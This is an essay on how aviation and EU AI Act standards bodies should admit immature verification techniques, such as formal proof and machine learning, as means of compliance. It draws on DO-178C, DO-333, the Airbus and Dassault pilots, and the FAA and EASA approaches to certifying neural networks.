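# How standards bodies should admit immature AI verification techniques as means of compliance

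## What a means of compliance is and who accepts it

A means of compliance is a way, accepted by the regulator, of showing that a product meets a legal requirement. Each requirement usually has several. The term is common in civil aviation, where the law tends to state the required result and leave the technical detail to standards. Committees of engineers write the standards, regulators decide whether to recognise them, and manufacturers follow them because that is the surest way to get a product approved.

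This works well as long as engineers check products in the ways the committee had in mind, but less well when somebody develops a new way of checking. Between 1992 and 2011, the aviation industry had to decide what to do about formal methods (mathematical analyses of a model whose syntax and meaning are exactly defined) and model-based verification, in which engineers check a model of the software, often by simulation. It now faces the same decision about machine learning, as do the committees that write standards for the European Union's AI Act and the international committees that work on evaluating the most capable AI models.

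### Requirement, objective, technique and evidence

For small airplanes in the United States, *14 C.F.R. § 23.2010* requires an applicant (the company seeking approval) to use a means of compliance that the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has accepted. Industry standards can qualify. In its guide to that section, the FAA (2017) defines a means of compliance as a detailed design standard that achieves the safety intent of the regulation. It uses a separate term, "method of compliance", for how the applicant will show compliance, for instance by flight test or analysis. Usage elsewhere is looser. For airborne software, regulators call the whole software standard a means of compliance, including the checking methods it describes.

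The term "means of compliance" can cover four things that are easily confused: the legal requirement, the objective, the technique and the evidence. The legal requirement is what the law demands, such as section 25.1309 of the federal rules, which covers equipment, systems and installations on large airplanes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how an applicant can meet that section by relating the severity of each failure to its probability. An objective is what a standard requires the developer to show, stated independently of the technique used to show it. For example, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has an objective that high-level requirements "are accurate and consistent", as quoted in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025). The technique is the method of checking whether the objective is met. Two engineers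 might read the requirements against a checklist, or a program might search a formal version of them for contradictions. The evidence is the record that the technique leaves for the regulator to inspect, such as the review minutes or the program's output.

The separation matters because a technique can change while the objective stays the same. Holloway points out in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that DO-178C describes activities for reaching each objective but lets the applicant substitute others if the authority approves. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed for the FAA the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found that activities played almost no part in it, so they treated the activities as suggestions. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*,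 also reads the standard as specifying what a developer must achieve but not how.

A technique earns credit when a regulator agrees that evidence from it satisfies an objective, wholly or in part. Credit is narrow in scope. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from a company that sells programming tools, explains this for tool qualification, the process of showing that a software tool can be trusted for the work it replaces or automates. A tool is qualified only within one project and for a specific credit, so off the shelf it is at most "qualifiable".

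### How an aviation standard gains its force

Two private bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write the software standards. They work through joint committees and publish the same text under different numbers, so DO-178C is also ED-12C. The first DO-178 dates from 1982. DO-178B, a complete rewrite, followed in December 1992. The committee for DO-178C first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and RTCA published the standard that December.

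Publication alone gave DO-178C no regulatory standing. The FAA recognised it some nineteen months later, on 19 July 2013, in the advisory circular *Airborne Software Assurance* (2013). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed that September with its own kind of document, which it calls an acceptable means of compliance.

The current versions are the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017). Both agencies describe the standard as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, and neither requires it. An applicant who prefers another route in Europe has to show an equivalent level of software safety and obtain EASA's approval for each product. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative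 Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* explains that a company that follows the accepted means is presumed to comply with the rules, and the authorities must honour that presumption. A company that takes another route loses the presumption and has to prove that it complies, which makes the standard less voluntary in practice than it is in law.

Regulators review standards before accepting them, and may change or reject parts. In November 2026 the FAA updated its list of accepted standards for small airplanes, *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026). It accepted many of the documents unchanged, rewrote clauses in others, and rejected one standard's tables of which requirements apply to which airplanes. It also noted that the list is for traditional designs and that novel ones need their own evaluation. A regulator can still ask for more evidence after it has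 accepted a means of compliance. In its 2024 guidance on section 25.1309, the FAA reserves the right to do so if it learns that following the guidance would not produce compliance.

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes a scheme in which developers produce the evidence, accredited evaluators called designated engineering representatives assess it, and the authorities oversee the evaluators. A new technique therefore has to make sense to many people who were never on the committee.

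### What DO-178C asks for

DO-178C assumes that someone has already analysed the safety of the whole aircraft system. That analysis supplies the software's requirements and its development assurance level, which grades how severe a failure would be and so sets how much evidence the developer must produce. Holloway explains that the standard relies on an unstated inference that software is safe enough if it meets its requirements and those requirements contain everything needed for safety. Because DO-178C is about correctness, it does not address mistakes in the safety analysis.

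From there the developer works downwards, following steps that DO-178C took over from DO-178B. Brown, Delseny and colleagues lay them out in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*. System requirements lead to high-level requirements for the software, and these lead to a software architecture and low-level requirements, from which programmers write the source code. A compiler turns the source code into executable code, which the developer loads onto the target computer. At every step the developer has to verify the result, both by itself and against the step before.

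DO-178B has three forms of verification: review, analysis and test. A review is a qualitative judgement, typically by an engineer who reads the material. An analysis is repeatable, so a second person should get the same answer. Reviews and analyses cover the requirements, the architecture and the source code. For the executable code, DO-178B relies on tests, in which the developer runs the code on cases drawn from the requirements, including abnormal conditions.

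The developer also checks whether the tests were thorough enough by measuring how much of the code they exercised. Code that no test reached may point to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. How much of the code the tests must exercise depends on the level. The table combines the failure categories in *DesCert* (2022) with the coverage rules Holloway reports.

| Level | Effect of a software failure | What the tests must have exercised |
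|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | As for level B, and each condition within a decision must independently affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | Every entry and exit point, and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No coverage of code structure required |
| E | No effect | No objectives apply |

Software in a flight control computer is typically level A, and passenger entertainment software is level E. The rule for level A, modified condition/decision coverage, was a compromise, because the committee wanted developers to explore all the logic but recognised that they could not. A decision that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven well-chosen tests can be enough to show that each condition affects the outcome. For levels B and C, Holloway found little official rationale beyond statements that the committee considered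 the coverage sufficient. It is difficult to show that a new technique can replace an old one when nobody has written down what the old one was meant to achieve.

New techniques enter DO-178C through supplements, which add to or change its objectives when a developer uses a particular technique. The three supplements cover model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, and regulators do not allow anyone to use them without the core standard. The formal methods supplement, DO-333, lets mathematical analysis replace some tests under certain conditions. One condition is that the analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports a claim as true when it may be false.

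### The European route to a presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards play the same role in EU product law as recognised RTCA and EUROCAE standards do in aviation. The European Commission explains in its public answers on AI standards that it sends a request to the European standards organisations and states which legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, it asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and robustness. Their joint committee, JTC 21, founded in June 2021, drafts them. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment, but they do not write the text.

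Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard (the Commission expected the first ones for the Act in 2026), the Commission assesses whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union. Only this last step creates the presumption of conformity, under which a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that doubts the product's conformity then bears the burden of disproving it.

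In its original wording, *Article 40* of the AI Act extends the presumption to systems that conform to harmonised standards "or parts thereof", but only as far as those standards cover the requirement in question. For example, a provider that follows a standard on robustness is not presumed to meet the requirement on human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has since changed parts of the Act, but the European Commission's text of *Article 32*, from the July 2026 consolidation, has the same limit for the bodies that assess conformity.

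In aviation terms, the Act sets the legal requirements, the standard's clauses set the objectives, and an annex maps the clauses to the requirements. The drafters decide whether a clause also names a technique. If it does, and a provider can satisfy the clause just by applying that technique, the presumption of conformity in effect covers the technique too. The authorities then have to prove any weakness in it.

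Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have no such effect until a law or a regulator adopts them. CEN can adopt an ISO text as a European standard, and the Commission says it prefers to build on international work but does not always do so. The Commission found that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not match the quality management system in the Act, so it asked for a new standard. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company no presumption of conformity.

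### What makes a technique immature

People in the field often call techniques mature without saying what maturity means. In 2010 Brown and colleagues judged many formal methods mature enough for routine use on avionics, but they set no test for maturity. The nearest thing to an official list of criteria is in the FAA's 2017 guide for small airplanes, where the agency tells its staff what to weigh when an applicant proposes a new means of compliance. The factors include past engineering practice, the technical quality of the proposal, the applicant's ability, how controversial or confusing the method is, and the safety risk. That list is sensible for a single application, but it suits a committee less well because it mixes the technique up with the company and the product. A committee can handle immaturity more easily by treating it as four separate gaps.

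One problem with an immature verification technique is that nobody knows how often it passes a faulty product. Reviews and tests also miss faults, but engineers have long experience with these methods. For formal analysis, a proof of soundness can partly substitute for that experience, provided the tool works and the assumptions hold.

Another is unclear scope, where the technique gives good results but people cannot tell which objectives or products they apply to. For example, a proof about source code does not establish what the executable code will do, because a compiler translates one into the other. The committee's formal methods subgroup dealt with this by proposing an extra objective, which requires the developer to show that the proved property still holds after compilation.

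A technique may also lack an agreed procedure. Two competent teams can then apply it differently to the same product and get answers they cannot compare, and a regulator cannot tell careful work from careless work. Formal methods were roughly in this position in 1992, when DO-178B briefly mentioned them as a possible alternative.

Finally, there may be too few people able to judge the results. The FAA warns applicants that a new means of compliance may require involvement from its technical specialists, its chief scientific advisors and other government agencies. If those people are scarce, either applicants wait or the authority accepts their claims without checking them.

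These gaps may close at different times. Engineers were applying formal methods to source code in the 1970s. Yet Brown and colleagues report that much of the practical experience with tools came after 1992, and more theory would not have supplied that experience.

### Admitting a technique too early or too late

If a committee admits a technique that misses more faults than anyone realised, developers who follow the standard in good faith are still presumed to comply. The harm falls first on passengers or on people affected by an AI system, who had no part in the choice. The authorities must then find the weakness and prove it case by case. If they succeed, developers must produce new evidence for products they thought were finished.

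When a committee waits too long, the burden falls first on the developer who wants to use the technique. That company has to argue for equivalence, often product by product, and the FAA tells applicants to allow extra time for this. The agency also does not share one applicant's proposal with others without permission, so a second company may have to repeat the first one's work. Large manufacturers can probably handle the extra work more easily than small ones. The public can also lose if the new technique finds faults that the old ones miss. For example, a formal analysis can sometimes establish that something will never happen, which no finite set of tests can do in general.

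It is not obvious whether committees are more likely to admit techniques too early or too late. Developers who would gain from early admission are often represented on them, while passengers rarely are. But a company whose products already pass under the old rules has little reason to hurry, and agreement among many parties is slow. Either mistake can last. DO-178C came nineteen years after DO-178B, and as late as 2017 the FAA still let developers with established DO-178B processes use them, under certain conditions, for new software.

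## Approve single projects before writing a standard

DO-178B briefly mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative in 1992, and the supplement followed in 2011. Between those dates, a few manufacturers tried mathematical proof on real aircraft software, and Airbus got the authorities to accept it in place of some tests. People who worked on these projects later sat on the committee that wrote the supplement.

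### What the 1992 clause allowed

The clause let an applicant propose a formal method but gave no credit for it in advance. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that DO-178B treated formal verification as a possible supplement to testing but not necessarily a replacement for it. A company that wanted to drop tests had to persuade the authority that proof would satisfy the same objectives.

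The difficulty depended on what the proof replaced. Engineers from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory Onera explained in 2009 that when a formal analysis replaced a review or another analysis, the main extra job was to qualify the tool (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*). To do so, the applicant chose representative cases and checked that the tool gave the expected answer on each.

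To replace tests, Airbus also had to show that what it had proved about the source code still held after compilation. Since a proof does not run any code, Airbus needed a substitute for measuring how much of the code the tests had exercised.

### Airbus replaces unit tests with proofs

Airbus began with research on Caveat, a tool for analysing safety-critical C programs, which Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues described in *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (1999). In 2001 it began giving formal tools to its avionics development teams, which used Caveat on real products from 2002, including a critical application for the A380. Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris report in *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* that proof replaced unit tests, which check each small piece of code by itself, in the A380 application. Only the design phase and the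 unit checks changed, which probably made the proposal easier for the authorities to judge.

Moy and Ledinot, writing with Hervé Delseny of Airbus and others, explain how "unit proof" works. During detailed design, an engineer writes the requirements for each C function in logic. Preconditions state what must be true when the function starts, and postconditions state what must be true when it finishes. A programmer then writes the function. A tool works out how data and control flow through the code, and the engineer compares the result with the design. Finally, the tool tries to prove that the code satisfies its requirements, and the engineer examines the results.

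*Formalise to automate* (2018), a later Airbus paper by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, includes a real example of a function that tells other software whether a data transfer has finished. The function must return the busy code if the hardware's "busy" bit is set, the error code if the bit is clear but the hardware has recorded an error, and the success code otherwise. The proof covers all possible values, while a unit test would try only a few chosen ones.

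Airbus replaced the coverage measurement with an argument that its set of proved properties was complete. The tool checked that the requirements specified a behaviour for every possible input, and engineers checked by hand that the requirements specified a value for every output. An independent reviewer also read the source code for parts that could never run. To account for compilation, engineers analysed the code that the compiler produced. Airbus kept its integration tests because it still wrote the high-level requirements in ordinary language and needed to check timing and hardware behaviour. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, the supplement that followed, DO-333, documents the A380 case.

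Airbus later used unit proof on parts of the A400M and the A350. Souyris and colleagues say that it was used on the most safety-critical programs but do not give an assurance level. Brahmi and colleagues report that the company's fly-by-wire, warning and communication software is typically level A to C. Airbus therefore seems to have started near the highest assurance level, whereas regulators now advise companies to start machine learning near the lowest. The difference is reasonable because a sound proof gives a strong guarantee about a narrow question, and the rest of the DO-178B process could still catch other mistakes.

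### Static analysis took longer in some cases

Airbus also adopted two tools that analyse executable code. aiT uses a model of the processor to calculate an upper bound on each task's running time, and StackAnalyzer calculates an upper bound on the memory a task's stack can use. Airbus qualified both tools and used them to meet DO-178B objectives.

Experts disagree about whether such tools replaced tests. Moy and Ledinot write that this kind of analysis is not seen as an alternative to testing. Yet in 2010 Brown and colleagues named execution time and stack use as properties for which formal methods could replace tests, and Delseny co-wrote both papers. The disagreement may arise partly because DO-178B lists both properties under the accuracy and consistency of the source code, as the tool vendor AbsInt points out. Developers meet that objective by review or analysis, so a tool that calculates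 the bounds may not remove any required test.

Astrée, a tool that proves the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero, needed more time. It is sound, but it can raise false alarms, and an engineer has to investigate each one. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (2007), Souyris and Delmas concluded that even a small number of false alarms had to be reduced to zero. By 2009 Astrée could analyse 500,000 lines of the kind of control program its developers had specialised it for, with almost no false alarms, but Airbus still listed it as a technique under validation. By 2018 it was part of the process Airbus was introducing on new projects.

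It makes more sense for a committee to ask whether one kind of analysis is mature for one kind of program than to ask whether "formal methods" are mature. In 2009, the answer to the broader question would have been different for each of these tools.

### What the pilots saved

Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, especially during maintenance, but they give no figure for Airbus. Five years later, Brahmi and colleagues wrote that the effect of formal methods on efficiency at Airbus was still limited, partly because engineers spent so much time preparing inputs for the tools. Verification still accounted for about 70% of development costs.

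Airbus responded by having engineers write their designs in formal languages, from which software generates most of what the proof tools need. It was trying this on two medium-sized projects. Unit proof could handle about 90% of the code, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once engineers supplied the loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop repeats). Brahmi and colleagues expected a 50% productivity gain in design and unit verification but had no firm measurements yet. Airbus had not reached its target of cutting the cost of that work by 75%.

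From 2004, Dassault-Aviation experimented with formal verification to check that the flight control software of its Falcon business jets would keep working properly with abnormal inputs. Moy and Ledinot describe software units of about 50,000 lines, with a few hundred properties to prove. Most of these properties required only that a value stay within a certain range. One type of analysis proved about 85% of them and another proved the rest.

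Setting up the analysis took roughly a person-month, about as long as the manual check it replaced, but engineers had to repeat the manual check for every release. Dassault therefore saved nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Moy and Ledinot present the analysis as an alternative to robustness testing, but they also say Dassault had been relying on design rules and human analysis, because tests for this purpose would have been costly and inconclusive. The pilot is good evidence that a tool can replace that human analysis, but weaker evidence that it can replace tests.

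In the United States, Lockheed Martin used SPARK, a set of proof tools for the Ada programming language, on the control software of the C-130J transport aircraft in 1997. BAE Systems later used SPARK to prove critical properties of the same software during maintenance.

These results are mostly about effort. A committee also needs to know how many faults proof misses compared with unit testing, but neither the 2009 paper nor the 2013 paper makes that comparison. The committee could at least question people who had done the work. Delseny was a member of the working group for DO-178C, and Emmanuel Ledinot represented Dassault in its formal methods group. The drawback is that companies with an interest in the supplement both supplied evidence for it and helped write it.

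### Issue papers, certification review items and special conditions

An FAA project starts with a certification plan. Under the FAA notice *N 8110.118*, the plan should include the rules the applicant thinks apply, a compliance checklist and enough detail for the agency to decide how closely to get involved. If the applicant wants to use a method that existing guidance does not cover, the FAA can open an issue paper that describes the problem and the agency's position. The applicant responds, and the two revise the text until they agree on how the applicant will show compliance. The applicant then produces the evidence and the FAA reviews it. The product still has to pass that review, because this kind of issue paper does not approve it.

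EASA's equivalent is the certification review item (CRI), which records how the agency and the applicant have settled a difficult point in a project.

A special condition changes the requirement itself. Regulators write one when a design has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, and it applies only to that design. For example, Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Proposes Special Conditions for HondaJet Echelon HA-480*, reports that the FAA proposed a safety factor of 1.67 for the pressure vessel of a business jet that will fly at up to 47,000 feet. The FAA publishes such proposals, so competitors can read and comment on them, whereas issue papers and CRIs usually stay between the authority and the applicant.

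An issue paper or a CRI is normally enough for a new verification technique, because the technique changes only how applicants show compliance with the requirement. Machine learning is less straightforward, since some of the existing objectives may not suit it. EASA uses both special conditions and CRIs for early applications, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

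### The Recommended Cruise Level neural network

The best-documented American case is a small project by Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can do this but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, Collins and the FAA could treat the function as level D.

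According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins said at a conference panel that the network did not offer a new capability. Collins chose the function to find out whether it could get machine learning through certification at all, and it worked with the FAA for more than a year.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins first submitted a white paper describing the network's design and intended use, including its operational design domain (the range of conditions it is supposed to work in). The white paper also explained where the training data came from, how Collins had prepared them, and which tools and settings it had used for training. It gave test results to show that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

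Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper under special project number SP06883WI-Q. It applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its assurance requirements on the ground that the network was only one component of a larger piece of software.

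Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Darren Cofer) works for Collins, conclude that companies can certify novel machine learning under existing processes if they supply good enough data and analysis. The case supports a narrower conclusion, because DO-178C's coverage requirements start only at level C and the pilot did not have to work out how to meet them with a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues themselves point out that engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from the usual coverage measures. Every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

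The task was also unusually easy to check. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommended altitude, so engineers can presumably compare the network's answer with a trusted one for as many inputs as they like. They cannot do this for a network that recognises runways or obstacles in camera images, because somebody first has to label the right answers. The case is mainly evidence that an applicant and the FAA can agree on a procedure for a frozen network with a low-risk job.

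### Applications first or guidance first

The FAA and EASA disagree about what should come next. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the FAA's strategy "applications-first" and EASA's "standards-first".

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls for using existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate, and for starting with lower-risk applications. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024), a presentation by the agency's chief scientist for AI, describes this as moving "from specific projects to generalized understanding". The argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows which evidence will be informative. A rule written to cover every use will probably require some of the wrong evidence, while reviewing a real product forces the applicant and the regulator to be specific.

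The FAA cares more about the finished model than about how the developer built it. It is concerned that ED-324/ARP6983, the standard for machine learning that EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting, concentrates too much on the development process. The FAA wants to know, for example, how large the expected error is, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Applications for single projects can show whether these measures are practical.

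In its roadmap, the FAA describes case-by-case agreement as agile but acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to market adoption. A company has to invest in a product before it knows what evidence the agency will want.

EASA tries to reduce that uncertainty. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and its first concept paper on machine learning in 2021. The 283-page second concept paper, from 2024, sets out objectives for developers of the two lower of EASA's three levels of AI application. Applicants can see in advance what the agency expects, and they all argue in the same terms, which makes their evidence easier to compare. The agency also said that it would not at first accept machine learning in components at levels A or B, and that it would accept only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected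 the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

An agency that writes a standard first may ask for something that nobody knows how to provide. One of EASA's objectives requires quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning a numerical limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. EASA had to support a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways of meeting it. Guidance can also take a long time to become law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had still not responded to the public comments the following September. Meanwhile, it had issued a new concept paper that added reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

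In practice the two strategies overlap. EASA ran joint research projects with companies while it was developing its concept papers, and it uses CRIs for early applicants. Pham says EASA's work, and the industry's experience with it, helped inform the FAA's roadmap. In June 2026 the agencies said their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

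The history of formal methods favours approving individual applications before writing a standard. Airbus was using proof in development nine years before the supplement appeared, and it had to answer the same questions about compilation and coverage that the supplement later had to address. But Airbus could argue from existing objectives that everybody understood. A neural network developer cannot always do that, because measures such as code coverage mean little for a neural network.

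Draft objectives are worth publishing early, as EASA did, even when no technique is ready. Regulators should treat them as provisional and change them if pilot projects show that they are impossible to meet or too easy. A standards body should add an objective to a standard only after several pilot projects have met it. One level D advisory function is not enough, and neither agency has approved enough machine learning to show that its own sequence is better.

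### Large firms and confidential agreements

An obvious objection is that this approach favours large companies. Airbus, Dassault, Lockheed Martin and Collins could all afford specialists and long discussions with a regulator. The moderator of the 2025 panel, who had spent 20 years at the FAA, said that most advanced flight systems had entered service first in business aviation, because operators there had the money and the incentive to invest in certification. He expected machine learning to do the same.

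Smaller companies have had some influence through research. Daedalean, a start-up that develops neural networks for aircraft, carried out two joint studies with EASA. AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021) reports that the second study took ten months and that the agency used findings from both in its draft guidance. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), the public report on the second study, covers topics including how to ensure that a network's performance guarantees still hold after it is moved from the development computer to the aircraft.

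Daedalean also worked with the FAA on a system that helps pilots of small aircraft land by recognising runways in camera images. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, flight tests showed that it could identify runways that were not in its training data as well as those that were. The agency again published a report. But these were research projects, and a company cannot use a research report as an approval, so the objection is still fair when a company seeks credit for a product.

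Confidentiality makes the problem worse, because a small company cannot copy an agreement it has not seen. The public accounts of Recommended Cruise Level come from people at Collins and omit accuracy figures, dataset sizes and the pass marks that the FAA accepted. An outside committee could not repeat the assessment from these accounts.

Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that regulators publish more detailed issue papers and CRIs for common uses of AI. Agreeing to such publication would be a sensible condition for taking part in a pilot, provided that the company can first remove its designs and raw data. Companies have legitimate secrets, and some might refuse to take part if competitors could use the results for free. But Airbus has published a great deal about its methods since 1999, including the arguments it made to the authorities and the targets it missed. The 2018 paper contains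 source code and formal requirements from a real driver. EASA and Collins also published a joint study, ForMuLA, on formal methods for neural networks.

### What a pilot should publish

A committee first needs to know which objective the technique satisfied, at what assurance level, and which of the usual checks the developer dropped or kept. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the technique or the remaining tests showed that the objective was met. It also needs the argument that the authority accepted, its assumptions, and the pass marks, in enough detail for another team to follow the same procedure on a different product.

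The most important result to get from a pilot, and the hardest, is which faults the old and new methods each find in the same software. The developer should therefore run both methods during the pilot and report what each one found. If the software has too few faults for a useful comparison, engineers can insert some deliberately. Running both methods costs extra because the developer does not save any testing until the comparison is over, but without it the committee has little basis for saying that one method can replace the other.

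The table shows how much of this Airbus and Collins have disclosed in the accounts discussed above.

| What a committee needs | Airbus, unit proof | Collins, Recommended Cruise Level |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and level | Code meets its low-level requirements; exact level not given | Objectives not given; level D |
| Checks dropped and kept | Unit tests dropped, integration tests kept | Not given |
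| Argument the authority accepted | Outlined, with the extra analyses | Only the types of evidence |
| Pass marks | Tool must prove every property | Not given |
| Effort | Less than unit testing, but no figure | More than a year of work with the FAA |
| Faults found by old and new methods | Not given | Not given |

Results from failed pilots should be published too. A company is unlikely to advertise that a regulator rejected its evidence, so a committee that relies on conference papers will hear mainly about successes. The authority sees both and could publish a short account of each refusal without naming the applicant.

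## Set the conditions that evidence from the technique must meet

Once a few manufacturers had used proof on real aircraft, the committee had to decide what evidence to accept from everybody else. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, quotes a complaint from DO-178B users that there were no objective criteria for judging a formal methods project. The subgroup that wrote the supplement included Joyce and people from Airbus, Dassault, NASA, the FAA and EASA.

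The result was RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), or DO-333. It follows the core standard almost paragraph by paragraph, covering only what changes when a developer uses formal methods. A developer who writes requirements in a formal notation but verifies the software in the usual way does not need it.

### What a proof settles and what it leaves open

Suppose a function in a flight control computer calculates how far to move the elevator, the surface that pitches the aircraft up or down. It takes two 32-bit integers, the pilot's demand and a correction from the autopilot, both in tenths of a degree. It must never command more than 20 degrees in either direction. The code adds the two numbers. If the sum is above 200 it returns 200, if below −200 it returns −200, and otherwise it returns the sum.

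Each of the function's two inputs has 2³² possible values, so there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that ran a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Yet three tests, one for each path through the function, are enough to meet DO-178C's rule on code coverage, even at level A. A careful tester would add values just inside and outside the limits, but nearly all the pairs would remain untested.

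A proof goes through the same three cases. In the first the function returns 200, and in the second it returns −200, both within the limit. The third case arises only when the sum is neither above 200 nor below −200, so the returned value is again within the limit. These are the only possible cases, so the proof covers every pair of inputs without running the function.

But the requirement may be wrong. Perhaps the elevator should move no more than 15 degrees at high speed, and the engineer who wrote the requirement forgot this. The proof would still succeed. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains that a proof tool can show that code meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are correct. The requirement in this example is also too weak, because a function that always returned zero would satisfy it, and the elevator would not respond to the pilot.

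The proof also assumes that the computer adds correctly. A signed 32-bit integer cannot be larger than 2,147,483,647, so the sum would not fit if a fault upstream set both inputs to two billion. The C language leaves the result undefined, and on many processors the sum would wrap round to about −295 million. The function would then return −200, which is full movement in the wrong direction. An engineer can rule this out by assuming that both inputs stay between −1,000 and 1,000, but then someone has to ensure that they do.

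### Theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation

DO-333 divides formal analysis into three classes, and Wiels, Delmas and colleagues (2012), in *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software*, describe the same three.

The argument about the elevator function is a small example of theorem proving, which DO-333 calls a deductive method, and Airbus's unit proof is a larger one. Theorem proving can handle complex properties because it treats one function at a time, but engineers must write a formal specification for each function. Brown and colleagues warn that a proof can be difficult or impossible to construct, although checking a finished one automatically is usually trivial.

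In model checking, a program explores every possible behaviour of a model of the software. If some behaviour breaks the requirement, the program produces a counterexample that shows how. The model can have more states than the tool can handle. Counterexamples can also be hard to read, and Wiels and her colleagues at Onera built a tool to extract the useful parts after noticing how much time people spent trying to understand them.

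Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with approximations that are certain to include them. For example, if both elevator inputs lie between −1,000 and 1,000, the tool calculates that their sum lies between −2,000 and 2,000 and therefore fits in 32 bits. This takes little human effort, even on a large program. But the approximations also include values that never occur, so the tool can raise false alarms.

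Developers can use one class to support another. Airbus's theorem-proving tool assumes that sums do not overflow. Brahmi and colleagues report that Astrée, an abstract interpretation tool, checks that assumption. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies all three classes to the same flight guidance system.

### Three conditions for credit

A developer who wants credit for a formal analysis has to satisfy three conditions, whichever class it belongs to.

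The notation must have an exactly defined syntax and meaning. Otherwise an engineer could prove something about one reading of the code while the compiler implements another. AdaCore gives the example of Ada, which does not fully specify the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. If one part changes a variable that another part reads, the result depends on the order. SPARK, the subset of Ada used for proofs, avoids this problem by forbidding functions to have such side effects.

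The developer must also justify the claim that the analysis is sound. An unsound analysis can pass a faulty function, so it can't justify dropping tests that might have found the fault. Joyce lists four places where soundness matters: the formal system itself, the software tool, any axioms that engineers add, and their assumptions about the subject matter. If even one added axiom contradicts the others, anything can be proved, including that a faulty function is correct.

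Some formal tools are unsound by design but can still be useful for finding faults. DO-333 does not prohibit this use, but the developer gets no credit when such a tool finds nothing wrong.

DO-333 does not specify what evidence of soundness a developer should give a certification authority, which worried Joyce. He attributed such gaps to the subgroup's wish to accommodate many kinds of formal method, including future ones. NASA later funded a study in which Bush, Oglesby and Bhatt assessed soundness problems that might affect the qualification of tools in three categories. AdaCore advises applicants to get details of the underlying theory from the tool provider and to send their justification to the authority early.

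Finally, the developer must describe and justify every assumption, such as those about the target computer or the range of values a sensor can send. A proof applies only when its assumptions hold, and it gives no warning when they fail. In the elevator example, a reviewer who saw only the word "proved" would not know that the result depended on a limit of 1,000 that another part of the system must enforce.

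### A formal model may leave things out only on the safe side

A proof applies to a formal statement of the requirement, but the original requirement is usually in ordinary language, so someone has to check that the two match. DO-333 makes this check a separate objective, which the developer meets by review or analysis. The formal version must be a conservative representation, meaning that anything true of it is also true of the original.

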